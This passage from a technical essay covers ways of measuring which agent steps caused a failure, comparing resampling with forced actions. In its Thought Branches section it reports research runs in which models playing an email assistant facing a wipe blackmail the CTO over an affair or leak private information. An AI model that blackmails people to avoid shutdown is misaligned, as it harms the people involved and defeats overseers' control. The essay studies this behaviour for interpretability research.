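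*ReplayRCA* allows each model one forced action per failure and averages the results over five continuations, so a model's score is not the best of several attempts. Across the 62 failures, the actions chosen by the best model, Grok 4.7, led to success 55.8% of the time. Picking the most successful action for each failure from all 13 models raises the figure to 72.3%. Some of this increase is real, because different models solved different cases, but some comes from picking the luckiest results. If five alternatives each had a true success rate of 10% and were each continued five times, the highest observed success rate among them would average 26%.

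An investigator can remove this bias by using one set of continuations to choose the best alternative and a new set to estimate its Q. The claim that some fix exists is then based on one named action and its measured success rate.

### Information from hindsight

Even an accurate Q can mislead if the person or model that wrote the correction knew more than the agent did. In the earlier example, the agent has to guess which of two identical-looking files contains a customer's address. A model that has read the failed run knows which file was wrong, so it makes the agent open the other one. Every continuation may now succeed, and Q for opening that file is in fact 1. But with the information it had, the agent could not have had more than a 50% chance of choosing the right file. The forced action also supplied the missing information, so the success rate measures the combined effect of the action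 and the information.

In an example from AgenTracer, several agents had to find the region with the highest sales of infant formula in the first quarter of 2024. The browsing agent fetched a file with the wrong date at step 2, but the mistake became clear only at step 11. A model that has read step 11 can easily correct step 2. Whether the browsing agent should have known better depends on what it could see at the time. If the date was in the file's name, the agent could have avoided the mistake. If the date appeared only inside the file, the better lesson might be to check the contents after opening it.

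The correct answer is the most obvious kind of hindsight. *CausalFlow* tells the model not to use it directly, and its researchers tested whether it helped anyway by removing it from the prompt. The table shows the share of individual corrections that succeeded:

| Tasks | Failed runs compared | With the correct answer | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 98 | 60.9% | 61.4% |
| MBPP | 68 | 54.3% | 60.6% |
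| SealQA Hard | 21 | 62.6% | 41.4% |
| MedBrowseComp | 61 | 64.7% | 58.7% |

The answer made no real difference in mathematics, and the programs did slightly better without it. On SealQA Hard, where the agent has to find facts on the web, removing the answer lowered the result by 21 points. A model that already knows the fact can direct the agent to the right search. The comparison covers only 21 runs, and a language model predicted the outcomes. That model might also favor corrections that point toward the expected answer. Both versions of the prompt still revealed that the run had failed.

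*ReplayRCA* tries to keep information out of the forced action. The models that choose the action see the complete failed run but not the reason it failed the final check. Before executing the action, the software deletes explanatory text, such as the reason for a refund, and shortens search terms and emails so that a model can't use them to pass information to the agent. The agent has to get any new information from the results of its tools.

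Of 792 valid replacements, 419 made the agent read something it had skipped, such as a policy document or an order. These replacements raised the success rate by an average of 41.1 points over a factual re-run, which repeats the agent's original action. The other 373 redid the faulty operation, for example by refunding a different amount, and raised the rate by an average of 46.5 points. A corrected amount gives the agent the result of a calculation it got wrong, whereas after a forced reading the agent still has to do the calculation itself.

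Some of the tasks included images, such as photographed damage forms. Two of the models could process only text, yet their corrections on these tasks worked about as well as the other models' corrections. Often the agent had never opened the image, and making it do so was enough. The text-only models could identify this omission from the finished run, but they couldn't have passed on what the image showed.

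The same benchmark gives some idea of how much knowing the outcome helps. Four models also acted as live supervisors on the 62 failed runs. They didn't know how each run would end, and could replace one action just before the agent did something irreversible. GPT-6.1 Sol improved the success rate by 45.2 points when it corrected finished runs and by 30.6 points as a supervisor. The other three models showed no clear difference between the two roles. As a supervisor, GPT-6.1 Sol often stepped in early and made the agent read a document, after which the agent could still make its original mistake. Supervisors also had fewer steps to choose from, but 90% of GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections to finished runs were at steps where a supervisor could have acted.

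An investigator can separate the effect of the information from the effect of the action more directly. They can show the model that writes the correction only h_(k-1), so that it has no more information than the agent had, or they can add the information to the agent's history and let the agent choose its own action. In the example with the two files, telling the agent which file is correct would probably help as much as forcing it to open that file, because the agent lacked only that fact. In the refund example, the agent needs no extra information to escalate the case to a human, so the success rate of 0.90 is due to the action.

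## How the two measurements are related and when they disagree

At step 2 of the refund run, the agent succeeds 6.4% of the time when the investigator resamples its decision and 90% of the time when the investigator forces it to escalate. Both figures are correct, and they differ because the agent rarely escalates on its own. The investigator can calculate the exact gap from the agent's action probabilities alone.

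### Deriving the relation

The derivation starts from the fact that V is the average of the Q values, weighted by the policy. Let f be the factual action and p its probability. The other actions together have probability 1 − p. Let Q_other be their average chance of success, weighted by how often the agent takes each of them. Leaving out the history, which is the same throughout, the average splits into two parts:

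V = p · Q(f) + (1 − p) · Q_other

To find out what a new decision adds, the investigator needs a comparison in which the decision stays the same. A factual re-run provides it, and succeeds with probability Q(f). Subtracting Q(f) from both sides gives

V − Q(f) = (1 − p) · (Q_other − Q(f))

The resampling gain is the improvement over a factual re-run when the agent decides again. It equals the gap in value between the average other action and the factual one, multiplied by the chance that the agent takes another action. Forcing an alternative a' and comparing it with the same factual re-run gives Q(a') − Q(f), a gap that isn't multiplied by that chance.

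In the refund run, the agent decides to refund with probability p = 0.95, and the run then succeeds with probability Q(f) = 0.02. Escalating, the only other action, succeeds with probability 0.90, so the gap is 0.88. The resampling gain is 0.05 × 0.88 = 0.044, which raises the probability of success from 0.02 to 0.064.

The factual re-run also corrects the harmless greeting's apparent effect of 0.231. Runs that repeat the same greeting also succeed 23.1% of the time, so the resampling gain is zero.

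Because the gap can't be more than 1, the gain can't be more than 1 − p. At step 2, the gain from resampling couldn't have been more than 0.05, however well escalating worked. So when the agent is nearly certain at a step, a small gain there is weak evidence that the decision didn't matter.

In theory, dividing the gain by 1 − p recovers the average gap, but it also magnifies the error. With 100 resampled continuations and 100 factual re-runs, the gain has a standard error of about 0.028. Dividing by 0.05 raises this to 0.56, far too large to estimate a gap of 0.88 usefully. Detecting the gain reliably would take about 320 continuations of each kind. With forcing, five escalations and five factual re-runs would show a significant difference 88% of the time.

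When the agent has more than two options, resampling and forcing can even point in opposite directions. Suppose a coding agent has three ways to repair a bug:

| Repair | Probability | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Second | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Third | 0.05 | 0.90 |

V is 0.24, so resampling lowers the chance of success by 0.06 compared with a factual re-run, while forcing the third repair raises it by 0.60. The agent chose better than it usually does in this situation, but the third repair would have been much better.

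### Four cases

The numbers in this table are invented, and each step has only two possible actions:

| Step | p | Q(f) | Q_other | V | Resampling gain | Forced gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-certain bad choice | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.066 | 0.016 | 0.80 |
| Even choice that matters | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Even choice that doesn't matter | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
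| Every action fails | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A coding agent might habitually edit a file without checking whether another program depends on it. Resampling that decision would barely improve the success rate, because the agent would repeat the mistake 98 times out of 100. Forcing it to check first would raise the chance of success by 0.80. An investigator who only resampled could easily conclude that the step was unimportant, or that the task was already bound to fail.

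When the agent guesses between two identical-looking files, both resampling the guess and forcing the other choice show a large effect on the outcome. The agent picks the better file half the time, so it needs no outside help to find it.

Suppose the agent is equally likely to open the customer's record before or after the order, and the choice doesn't affect whether the run succeeds. V is 0.45, the same as in the guess between files, so resampling alone can't distinguish the two cases. The factual re-runs do differ, succeeding 45% of the time here but only 5% of the time after the agent chooses the wrong file.

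In the last row, the agent has already sent money to the wrong account and can't get it back, so the run fails whether it apologizes or says nothing. With few continuations, this is hard to distinguish from the near-certain bad choice. If V is 0.066 in that case, there is about a one-in-four chance that 20 resampled continuations will all fail. Forcing the good alternative would then show that the run could still succeed. But to conclude that every action fails, the investigator needs a reason that covers all of them, such as a payment that nobody can reverse.

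### Agents that always make the same choice

A deterministic agent always takes the same action from the same history. Its factual action has p = 1, so the resampling gain is zero at every step, including the one where it went wrong. Only forcing can show what another action would have led to. If the environment is also deterministic, Q is either 0 or 1, and one continuation is enough to measure it.

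Bjarnason and colleagues found that a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee that a model will repeat its choice. Shah did get exact replays from a local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed. But a fixed seed only repeats one random draw, and the same model might choose differently with another seed. Greedy decoding involves no random draw, because the model always picks the most probable token.

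Greedy decoding can hide how close a decision was. Suppose an agent has a 51% probability of opening the wrong file and a 49% probability of opening the right one, with the same success rates as in the table. Resampling gains 0.39 if the agent samples its actions, but nothing if it decodes greedily, because it then opens the wrong file every time.

Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) studied close decisions of this kind in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*. They used a small language model with greedy decoding to run a committee of five agents, which discussed three designs for universal health coverage over 20 rounds. When they replayed the discussion without changing anything, all 16 continuations reproduced every later message and the final decision.

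They then disturbed the model's internal activations at a single token. When the two leading tokens were close, the text changed within the next ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 trials (11.8%). When the leading token was far ahead, the text did not change in any of 2,560 trials. This is indirect forcing, because the researchers pushed the model away from its usual choice without picking the replacement.

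The committee continued its discussion from 15 of these changes at close tokens. The later text differed in all 15 cases, the agents' preferences or the decision changed in four, and the final decision changed in three. The researchers chose continuations in which the text had already changed, so three out of 15 is not an estimate of how often a small change alters a decision. The three cases do show that a committee can reach the same decision in every exact replay but a different one after a few words are changed.

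### Getting both measurements from the same continuations

An investigator can force each likely action and use the continuations to get its Q value. Averaging these Q values, weighted by the agent's probability of choosing each action, gives V.

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) collected data that gives both measurements for single tokens in answers written by GPT-3.5. At each position in an answer, they took up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5%, forced each one, and generated 30 continuations from it. A second model then extracted the final answers. The answers that follow a forced token show the effect of forcing it, and averaging the results across all the tokens, weighted by their probabilities, shows what resampling at that position would produce.

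This can also be more accurate than ordinary resampling. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, give the variance of the weighted estimate when each action gets S continuations. For success and failure it is

Σ_a π(a)² · Q(a) · (1 − Q(a)) / S

Forcing 50 refunds and 50 escalations at step 2 of the refund run would estimate V with a standard error of 0.019, compared with 0.024 for 100 resampled continuations. Forcing would also measure the success rate of escalating to within about 0.04, while the resampled continuations would include only about five escalations.

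GPT-3.5's answers contained several choices that mattered. On one physics question, the model wrote 9.8 m/s² when the correct answer was 8.9. For the first digit, "9" had a probability of 54% and "8" had 29%. If "9" always led to a wrong answer and "8" always led to the right one, the gap in success rate between forcing "8" and forcing "9" would be 1, while resampling the digit would raise the success rate by at least 0.29.

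Another question involved an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Up to the 34th token, the most common final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. Then the model wrote "Mia", and almost all continuations ended with Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. Forcing "Robin" at that point led to completely different answers. Some important tokens looked trivial. In one math problem, the most common answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening parenthesis or the word "by".

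Bigelow and colleagues also measured how likely an answer was to avoid every such fork. At each position, they added up the probabilities of the tokens that would have greatly changed the distribution of final answers. These chances accumulate over a long text: if there is a 1% chance of a large change at each of 100 tokens, the chance of avoiding them all is only 37%. On average, it ranged from 13% to 33% across the seven tasks. (The formula printed in the paper multiplies the chances of a change rather than the chances of no change. That can't give these values, so it is probably a misprint.)

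The method takes a lot of compute, around a million tokens for each answer. It also leaves out unlikely tokens. If the omitted tokens have a total probability of 0.10, the estimate of V could be wrong by up to 0.10. In the refund example, escalation would only just reach the 5% threshold, and the investigator would never test it if its probability were 4%.

*Forking Fast* reduces the number of samples needed by combining results from neighboring positions, because the distribution of answers changes little between forks. In tests with two small models on 100 multiple-choice questions, this often improved the estimates as much as taking several times as many samples. At the largest forks, however, the combined estimates were slightly worse than the raw ones. Investigators most want to measure those forks, so they still need to sample many continuations there.

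### The advantage function in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent using the scores of its runs, has long relied on the same comparison. The advantage of an action is

A(h, a) = Q(h, a) − V(h)

The resampling gain is the negative of the factual action's advantage. At step 2, deciding to refund has an advantage of −0.044 and escalating has an advantage of +0.836. Advantages always sum to zero when weighted by the actions' probabilities, which here are 0.95 for refunding and 0.05 for escalating.

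*Direct Advantage Estimation* (Pan, Gürtler and colleagues, 2021) interprets the advantage as the causal effect of an action. With more than two actions, it isn't obvious which alternative to compare the action with. The paper compares it with what would normally have happened, which is the average over the policy. Forcing a different decision requires the investigator to choose the alternative.

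The same choice arises in training teams of agents. In *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) trained groups of units in the game StarCraft, where the whole team receives one score. An older method, difference rewards, replaces one agent's action with a default action and measures how the score changes. Foerster and colleagues argue that a good default is often hard to choose. Their method, COMA, instead averages over all the actions the agent could have taken, while keeping the other agents' actions the same. A trained model predicts the results, so COMA doesn't have to run each alternative.

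In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) sample several messages from the policy at each decision in a team of language-model agents, then force each one and continue the run to the end. They compare each message's success rate with the average of the others. Including the message in its own average would shrink the estimated difference. With four messages, the estimate would be three quarters of the true difference on average.

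For a two-agent team that solved mathematics problems, rankings based on four continuations per message had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference ranking based on 16. Two such references had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, so there was little room for improvement. The rankings of a model trained to predict the results from the same data reached only 0.29. Longer workflows gave less consistent rankings.

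Chen and colleagues also explain what goes wrong when an investigator replaces a message with an empty one. The comparison splits into two parts:

Q(a) − Q(empty) = (Q(a) − V) + (V − Q(empty))

The second part is the same for every message at that step. Suppose that doing nothing at step 2 of the refund run would succeed 30% of the time. Deciding to refund would then score −0.28 instead of −0.044, and escalating would score 0.60 instead of 0.836. Both scores are 0.236 lower, and running more continuations would not remove this offset. Actions at the same step are still ranked correctly, but comparisons between steps can be misleading because each step has its own offset.

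Even the advantage doesn't explain the whole change in an agent's prospects, because the environment can be lucky or unlucky too. The value drop at step k splits into

V(h_(k-1)) − V(h_k) = [V(h_(k-1)) − Q(h_(k-1), a_k)] + [Q(h_(k-1), a_k) − V(h_k)]

The first bracket is the resampling gain, and the second is the effect of the observation the agent received. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a quantity of the second kind the "advantage function of nature". Suppose an agent always searches for the refund rules, and the search returns an outdated page one time in ten. The agent succeeds 80% of the time with the current page and 10% with the outdated one, so Q is 0.73. If it gets the outdated page, the value drops by 0.63. The whole drop comes from the observation, and the resampling gain is zero because the agent always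 makes the same decision.

Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as separating skill from luck. In their example, Alice plays soccer badly, but her team wins because a new teammate, Megan, is very good. Before the game, the team seemed to have a 50% chance of winning, so an ordinary comparison gives Alice's play some credit for the win. A comparison that accounts for Megan's ability gives Alice almost none, because the team was likely to win anyway. Adjusting for Megan's ability is fair only because Alice's play did not affect it.

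Shah presents resampling in Causal Agent Replay as the same comparison made by COMA and by Mesnard and colleagues' method. It is closer to COMA, because Mesnard and colleagues' method tries to hold the chance events of the particular run fixed, while Causal Agent Replay samples them again.

### Hard and stochastic interventions in causal inference

Researchers who study causation distinguish between setting a variable to one value and changing the probabilities of its values. *A Calculus for Stochastic Interventions* (Correa and Bareinboim, 2020) uses smoking as an example. A complete ban would be an atomic, or hard, intervention because it sets smoking to zero for everyone. A policy that cut smoking among people under 21 by 90% would be a stochastic intervention.

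Forcing is a hard intervention on the agent's action, while resampling is a stochastic intervention that draws the action again from the agent's own policy. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for judging the actions of language models, covers both with one formula. The formula compares the action the agent took with a reference action drawn from a distribution q, which the researcher has to state. If q is the agent's policy, the result is the advantage. If q puts all its probability on one alternative, the result is the forced gap with its sign reversed.

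There are many possibilities between these two. Kennedy (2017), in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, multiplies the odds of a treatment by a number δ. If its original probability is e, the new probability is

δe / (δe + 1 − e)

For escalation at step 2 of the refund run, e is 0.05:

| δ | Probability of escalating | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
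| 1 (resampling) | 0.050 | 0.064 |
| 2 | 0.095 | 0.104 |
| 10 | 0.345 | 0.323 |
| 100 | 0.840 | 0.759 |
| No limit (forcing) | 1 | 0.900 |

An investigator who has measured the two Q values can calculate the whole table without running more continuations. The table suggests how much making the agent escalate more often would help. Doubling the odds of escalation would help only a little, since the agent would still decide to refund nine times out of ten. The calculation assumes that nothing else changes, but a new instruction to the agent would probably affect its later decisions too.

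Kennedy developed this approach for data about people, where a hard intervention may mean imagining a treatment for someone who had only a 1% chance of receiving it. *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance on well-being are selective* found that fewer than 3% of people in New Zealand who didn't attend religious services began to do so in any year. With so few people starting, the data could not show what would happen if everyone attended, so the study estimated the effect of making attendance more likely. Investigators who can restore an agent's history don't face this limit, because they can force the rare action.

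## Alternatives the agent would produce and alternatives it would not

An agent usually writes some reasoning before it calls a tool. In the refund example, it might write that the customer wants a refund and that it will issue one. If the investigator then forces it to escalate, the history contains a reason for one action followed by a different action. The agent may correct the escalation as a mistake, ignore it, or return to its original plan a few steps later. The continuations still give a fair estimate of Q for that exact history, but the agent would almost never produce it, so the estimate may be a poor guide to what happens when the agent itself decides to escalate.

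Macar and colleagues call a change on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and off-policy otherwise. Sentences written by a person or copied from another run, even a run of the same model, are usually off-policy.

### How models react to inserted text

Models that reason before answering are good at repairing damage to their reasoning. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, gave nine models 600 mathematics problems that all of them could solve. They stopped each model's reasoning at one of five points, made one of seven changes (such as adding a wrong calculation, an invented fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia), and had the model continue eight times. In most conditions, the models still solved nearly all the problems in at least five of the eight continuations. Early changes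 did more damage than late ones. Recovery often began with an expression of doubt such as "wait", and could more than triple the length of the reasoning. So an edit can change a run greatly without changing the final answer. An agent with a limited number of steps might even fail because the repair used too many of them.

Models also abandon inserted text that conflicts with their usual choices. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models to choose between pairs such as indie games and blockbuster games, and kept the questions that a model always answered the same way. They then inserted reasoning in favor of the other option, and Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual choice 48.6% of the time. When asked whether some of its text came from someone else, it identified about 35% of the insertions and never attributed its own text to someone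 else.

Recognizing an insertion and resisting it were largely separate. In 25% of these trials, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual choice but accepted the inserted text as its own, and in 11% it recognized the insertion but followed it anyway. An unfamiliar style mainly affected recognition, and an unfamiliar preference mainly affected resistance. So an investigator can't assume that a model has adopted an edit just because it didn't object.

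A weak effect also doesn't show that the model noticed the edit. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that four open models did no better than chance at recognizing edited reasoning unless the prompt included a warning, and usually only slightly better than chance with one. On two of the three tests, most of the models couldn't reliably tell that the second half of their reasoning was missing.

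Inserted text can also make a model less certain about what to write next. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens. Entropy was three to four times lower when models continued their own text than when they continued other text. This difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. After a forced step, a large model's later choices may therefore vary more than they normally would.

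### Keeping only the redraws that differ

To study a different decision without introducing unnatural text, an investigator can have the model resample the step and keep only the samples that differ in meaning from the original. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) develops this method for sentences of reasoning.

For each sentence S_i, they compare about 100 continuations that keep the sentence with 100 in which the model writes a new sentence T_i in its place. They discard the continuations where T_i means roughly the same as S_i. The importance of the sentence is

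importance(S_i) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T_i ≉ S_i) ‖ p(A) ]

A is the final answer when S_i stays, A′ is the final answer after a redraw, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

D_KL[P ‖ R] = Σ_x P(x) · ln(P(x) / R(x))

It is zero when the distributions are identical. It doesn't show whether the redraws were better or worse than the original.

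A small model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity of two lists measures how close the sentences are in meaning. Two sentences count as different if their similarity is below 0.8. That cutoff was the median in the data, so about half of all redraws counted as different by design. It can also miss important differences, because two sentences that differ only in a digit or the word "not" may have a very high similarity.

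The method estimates an average over the alternatives that the agent would naturally choose, weighted by how often it would choose each one. For success rates, this is Q_other from the previous section, where "other" now means different in meaning. The factor 1 − p, which made the resampling gain so small at near-certain steps, disappears. At step 2 of the refund run, the results are:

| What happens at step 2 | Chance of success | Divergence from the factual re-run |
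|---|---|---|
| Factual re-run | 0.02 | 0 |
| All redraws | 0.064 | 0.03 |
| Only redraws that differ | 0.90 | 3.2 |

Discarding the repeats makes the decision look about a hundred times more important. However, an average over natural alternatives can still hide the best one. In the earlier example of a coding agent with three ways to repair a bug, the two alternatives to the factual repair have an average success rate of only 18%, although one of them succeeds 90% of the time.

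Rare alternatives also remain a problem. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their estimates become unreliable with fewer than ten different redraws, and getting ten at step 2 of the refund run would take about 200 attempts. The investigator can save most of the computation by pausing each attempt once the new step is complete and continuing only those where the step differs from the original.

Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's solutions to ten hard mathematics questions, with one correct and one incorrect solution for each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed uncertainty were more important than calculations.

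In one problem, the model had to work out how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It was on course to answer 20, which is wrong, until it proposed in sentence 13 to convert the number to decimal first. Bogdan and Macar explain in a post about the work that different sentences at this point typically led to a wrong answer. An older method, which makes the model answer immediately after each sentence, did not reveal the importance of sentence 13 because the model had not yet done the conversion.

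### Handwritten sentences and the model's own

*Thought Branches* (Macar et al., ICLR 2026) tests whether natural replacements have different effects from handwritten ones. In the main scenario, a model plays Alex, an assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that Kyle Johnson, the new chief technology officer, will wipe it at 5 p.m. and that he is having an affair. In some runs, the model blackmails him by threatening to expose the affair. In a related whistleblowing scenario, the model reveals private information to others.

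For the blackmail scenario, the researchers collected 20 runs that ended in blackmail from each of four models: a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Qwen3-235B, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra and DeepSeek-R1. In the insertion experiment, they added a sentence that might discourage the model, such as one expressing doubt, raising an ethical concern or suggesting another approach, at the five positions in each run that resampling had shown to be most influential.

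The researchers wrote some of the inserted sentences by hand and took others from a different model or from another run of the same model. For the rest, they had the model write many candidates at the insertion point and chose those that expressed the intended meaning.

The first three kinds had effects clustered near zero. The resampled sentences had much larger effects, and for some kinds of sentence they eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing entirely. The researchers also examined the 128 characters before and after each insertion to see how the model reacted:

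| Scenario | Source of the sentence | No effect | Acknowledged, same plan | Changed plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% |
| Blackmail | Another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% |
| Blackmail | Same model, another run | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% |
| Blackmail | Resampled | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing | Handwritten | 14.0% | 7.5% | 78.5% |
| Whistleblowing | Another model | 25.7% | 3.8% | 70.5% |
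| Whistleblowing | Same model, another run | 17.8% | 4.5% | 77.8% |
| Whistleblowing | Resampled | 7.1% | 5.5% | 87.4% |

In slides about the paper, Macar and colleagues attribute the weak effects to error correction, in which the model ignores or overwrites text that doesn't fit. The table only partly supports this. In the blackmail scenario, the model reacted to 75.5% of the handwritten sentences and 88.6% of the resampled ones. If all the sentences it reacted to had been equally effective, the handwritten ones would have had about 85% of the effect of the resampled ones. Their actual effect was close to zero, so most of the difference must have another source.

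The model may have changed its plan briefly and returned to it later, outside the short window. A changed plan also isn't necessarily better. In one run, the researchers inserted "But wait, is this really the right approach?" while the model was thinking about Kyle's passcode. The model then considered telling others about Kyle's behavior so that the company would remove him. Changes in different directions could cancel out in the average.

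Resampled sentences were also more effective in two further tests. One used randomly chosen positions, and the other compared them with sentences composed by an AI agent that could see the probability the model assigned to each token. If the composed sentences were in fact likely, unfamiliar wording can't fully explain the difference.

The pattern was different in mathematics, where the model ignored handwritten sentences less often than resampled ones (9.2% compared with 32.3%) and changed its plan after them more often (64.7% compared with 55.1%). The resampled sentences still had a slightly larger average local effect, 3.84 compared with 3.49 on a scale from 0 to 5. A model therefore does not always disregard handwritten text. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context than a comment on a strategy does.

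### Ideas that return later

Macar and colleagues measure an idea's resilience by removing it repeatedly, because a model often returns to an idea that it has dropped. They resample the sentence that contains the idea, then find the sentence in the new continuation that is most similar to the original. If the similarity is above the median for their data, they count the idea as having returned and resample again from that point. The resilience score is the number of rounds before the idea no longer returns.

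Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models. They usually disappeared within one to four rounds, while plans were harder to remove.

The researchers' stricter measure of importance, which counts only continuations in which the idea never returns, is

importance++(S_i) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T_j ≉ S_i for all j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ]

Self-preservation statements scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. For a yes-or-no outcome with a probability near 50%, a divergence of this size means a change of two to four percentage points.

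Unlike resampling or forcing a single step, this measure restricts what the model can write for the rest of the run, so it tests something different. That restriction may explain part of the larger effect of plans. A model that never again writes anything resembling "threaten to expose the affair" can hardly carry out the blackmail, whatever made it drop the plan. The low score for self-preservation is more informative, since a model could easily blackmail someone without mentioning its own survival.

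### Two explanations for a weak effect

If forcing a sentence changes little, either the idea is unimportant or the model disregarded the sentence. Inserting a resampled sentence that expresses the same idea helps distinguish the two. For self-preservation, the handwritten and resampled sentences both had effects near zero. Together with the low resilience and low importance score, this is good evidence that these statements did little to cause the blackmail. The model may still have had a self-preservation motive, because a motive can influence a model that never states it. For doubt and ethical concerns, the resampled sentences had a large effect, so the weak effect of the handwritten ones was misleading.

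However, the natural versions may overstate how much an idea matters in general. A resampled sentence can be tested only where the model is willing to write it, and those may be the moments when it is already close to changing its mind. Suppose a run has equally many moments of two kinds, and the investigator draws ten candidate sentences at each:

| Moment | Chance that a redraw expresses doubt | Chance of at least one in ten | Fall in the blackmail rate after a doubt |
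|---|---|---|---|
| Model is wavering | 20% | 89% | 80 points |
| Model has decided | 1% | 10% | 5 points |

In this example, handwritten and natural doubts are equally effective at any given moment. But a handwritten doubt inserted at every moment would lower the blackmail rate by 42.5 points on average, while natural doubts would lower it by 73, because about nine out of ten would come from moments when the model could still go either way. Choosing the moments at random doesn't remove this bias, since natural doubts will still appear mostly at some of them. The investigator has to compare both kinds at the same moments and report how many moments produced no natural doubt.

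Natural sentences can also contain more than the intended idea. One resampled doubt in *Thought Branches*, "However, that's speculative", refers to a particular scheme for getting Kyle's passcode, while a general "Actually, I'm not sure about this" contains less information. *Text-Transport* (2023), which studies how texts affect readers, defines the natural effect as the combined influence of a feature and whatever usually accompanies it, such as the positive emotion that optimistic texts tend to express. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) instead defines the effect of the feature alone, averaged over all possible variations of the surrounding text. Selecting redraws by meaning gives something closer to the natural effect.

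The policy depends only on the history, so it makes no difference who wrote a sentence once it is there. The two kinds of edit can differ only in wording, position and formatting. Formatting is easy to overlook. When Wang and colleagues tested models on recorded coding runs, their software had added hidden tags to some messages, and Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a sign that the text wasn't its own.

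### From sentences to tool calls

Tool calls also have alternatives that the agent would produce itself. In *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026), agents resampled a tool call 16 times with everything before it unchanged. On average, the calls fell into about three groups with different meanings, so an agent could often take several different actions after the same reasoning.

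Li and colleagues use such alternatives to train coding agents. At up to four steps per run, they draw again from the policy, reject any call identical to the original and continue to the end. They prove that, at a given step, the expected difference between the two results is

Q(h_(k-1), a_k) − average of Q(h_(k-1), a) over the alternatives a

The weights in this average depend on how the alternatives are drawn. Li and colleagues use a temperature of 0.7, which favors likely actions. If the coding agent with three possible repairs normally picks one in a single draw at 1.0, drawing at 0.7 instead would reduce the average success rate of the other two from 18% to about 13%.

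The alternatives an agent would naturally produce aren't always sensible. Of 20,000 recorded alternatives, 12% were immediately invalid, though filtering these out only raised the trained agent's score from 36.2% to 36.4% in one small test. The method rejects only identical calls, so it lets through calls with trivial differences in wording. It also skips steps where the agent is nearly certain, so it would probably never examine a bad habit that the agent follows 98 times out of 100.

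To avoid a conflict between an action and the reasoning before it, an investigator can redraw both together, as Shah does by resampling whole steps. In the refund example, the investigator could redraw step 2 until the agent escalates and then continue from there, with the agent's own reasons in the history. But those reasons may also affect the result. An agent that escalates because it noticed the planted instruction may also warn the human about it, while an agent forced to escalate may not. The success rate then reflects both the reasoning and the action. Napa and colleagues point out that the interfaces of many closed models don't let an investigator insert matching reasoning by hand.

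The experiments in *Thought Branches* changed only sentences, which an agent can disregard. A payment, however, stays made even if the agent returns to its old plan. The weak effects of handwritten text are therefore more likely to recur with forced plans, messages and document searches, whose results the agent can ignore, than with irreversible actions. After forcing a step that the agent can ignore, the investigator should check whether the agent acts on it, since agents often failed to act on DoVer's edited instructions.

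## Chance drawn again or held fixed

After the changed step, the agent's later decisions can turn out differently, and so can events outside the agent. A tool may fail in one continuation and work in the next, or a simulated customer may give a different answer. Resampling and forcing, as investigators usually run them, both average over this randomness. They show what tends to happen from a given point, but not what would have happened in the failed run, where each chance event had already gone one way.

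### An example with a server

An agent might have to upload a report through either a website or a command-line tool, both of which depend on the same server, which is up half the time. In the run under study, the agent chose the website and failed because the server was down. If the investigator forces the command-line tool and draws the server's state again, half of the new continuations succeed. If the server stays down, as it was in the original run, they all fail, so the command-line tool would have failed in that run too.

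A factual re-run also succeeds half the time, so the forced gap is zero, and neither action looks better than the other. But the gap would also be zero if the two uploads used separate servers, each up half the time. Suppose the logs show that the second server was up while the first was down:

| Set-up | Factual re-run | Forced tool, new randomness | Forced tool, this run's randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
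| One shared server, which was down | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Separate servers, the tool's was up | 50% | 50% | 100% |

With new randomness, the two cases look the same. The last column shows that the choice of tool made no difference to the first failure but decided the second. That column is needed to explain a particular failure, but not to choose which tool the agent should use in future, since neither tool is better on average.

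The restored point determines which events count as chance. If the server had gone down before step k, the outage would be part of the environment's state, and a correct restoration would reproduce it.

### Pearl's three steps

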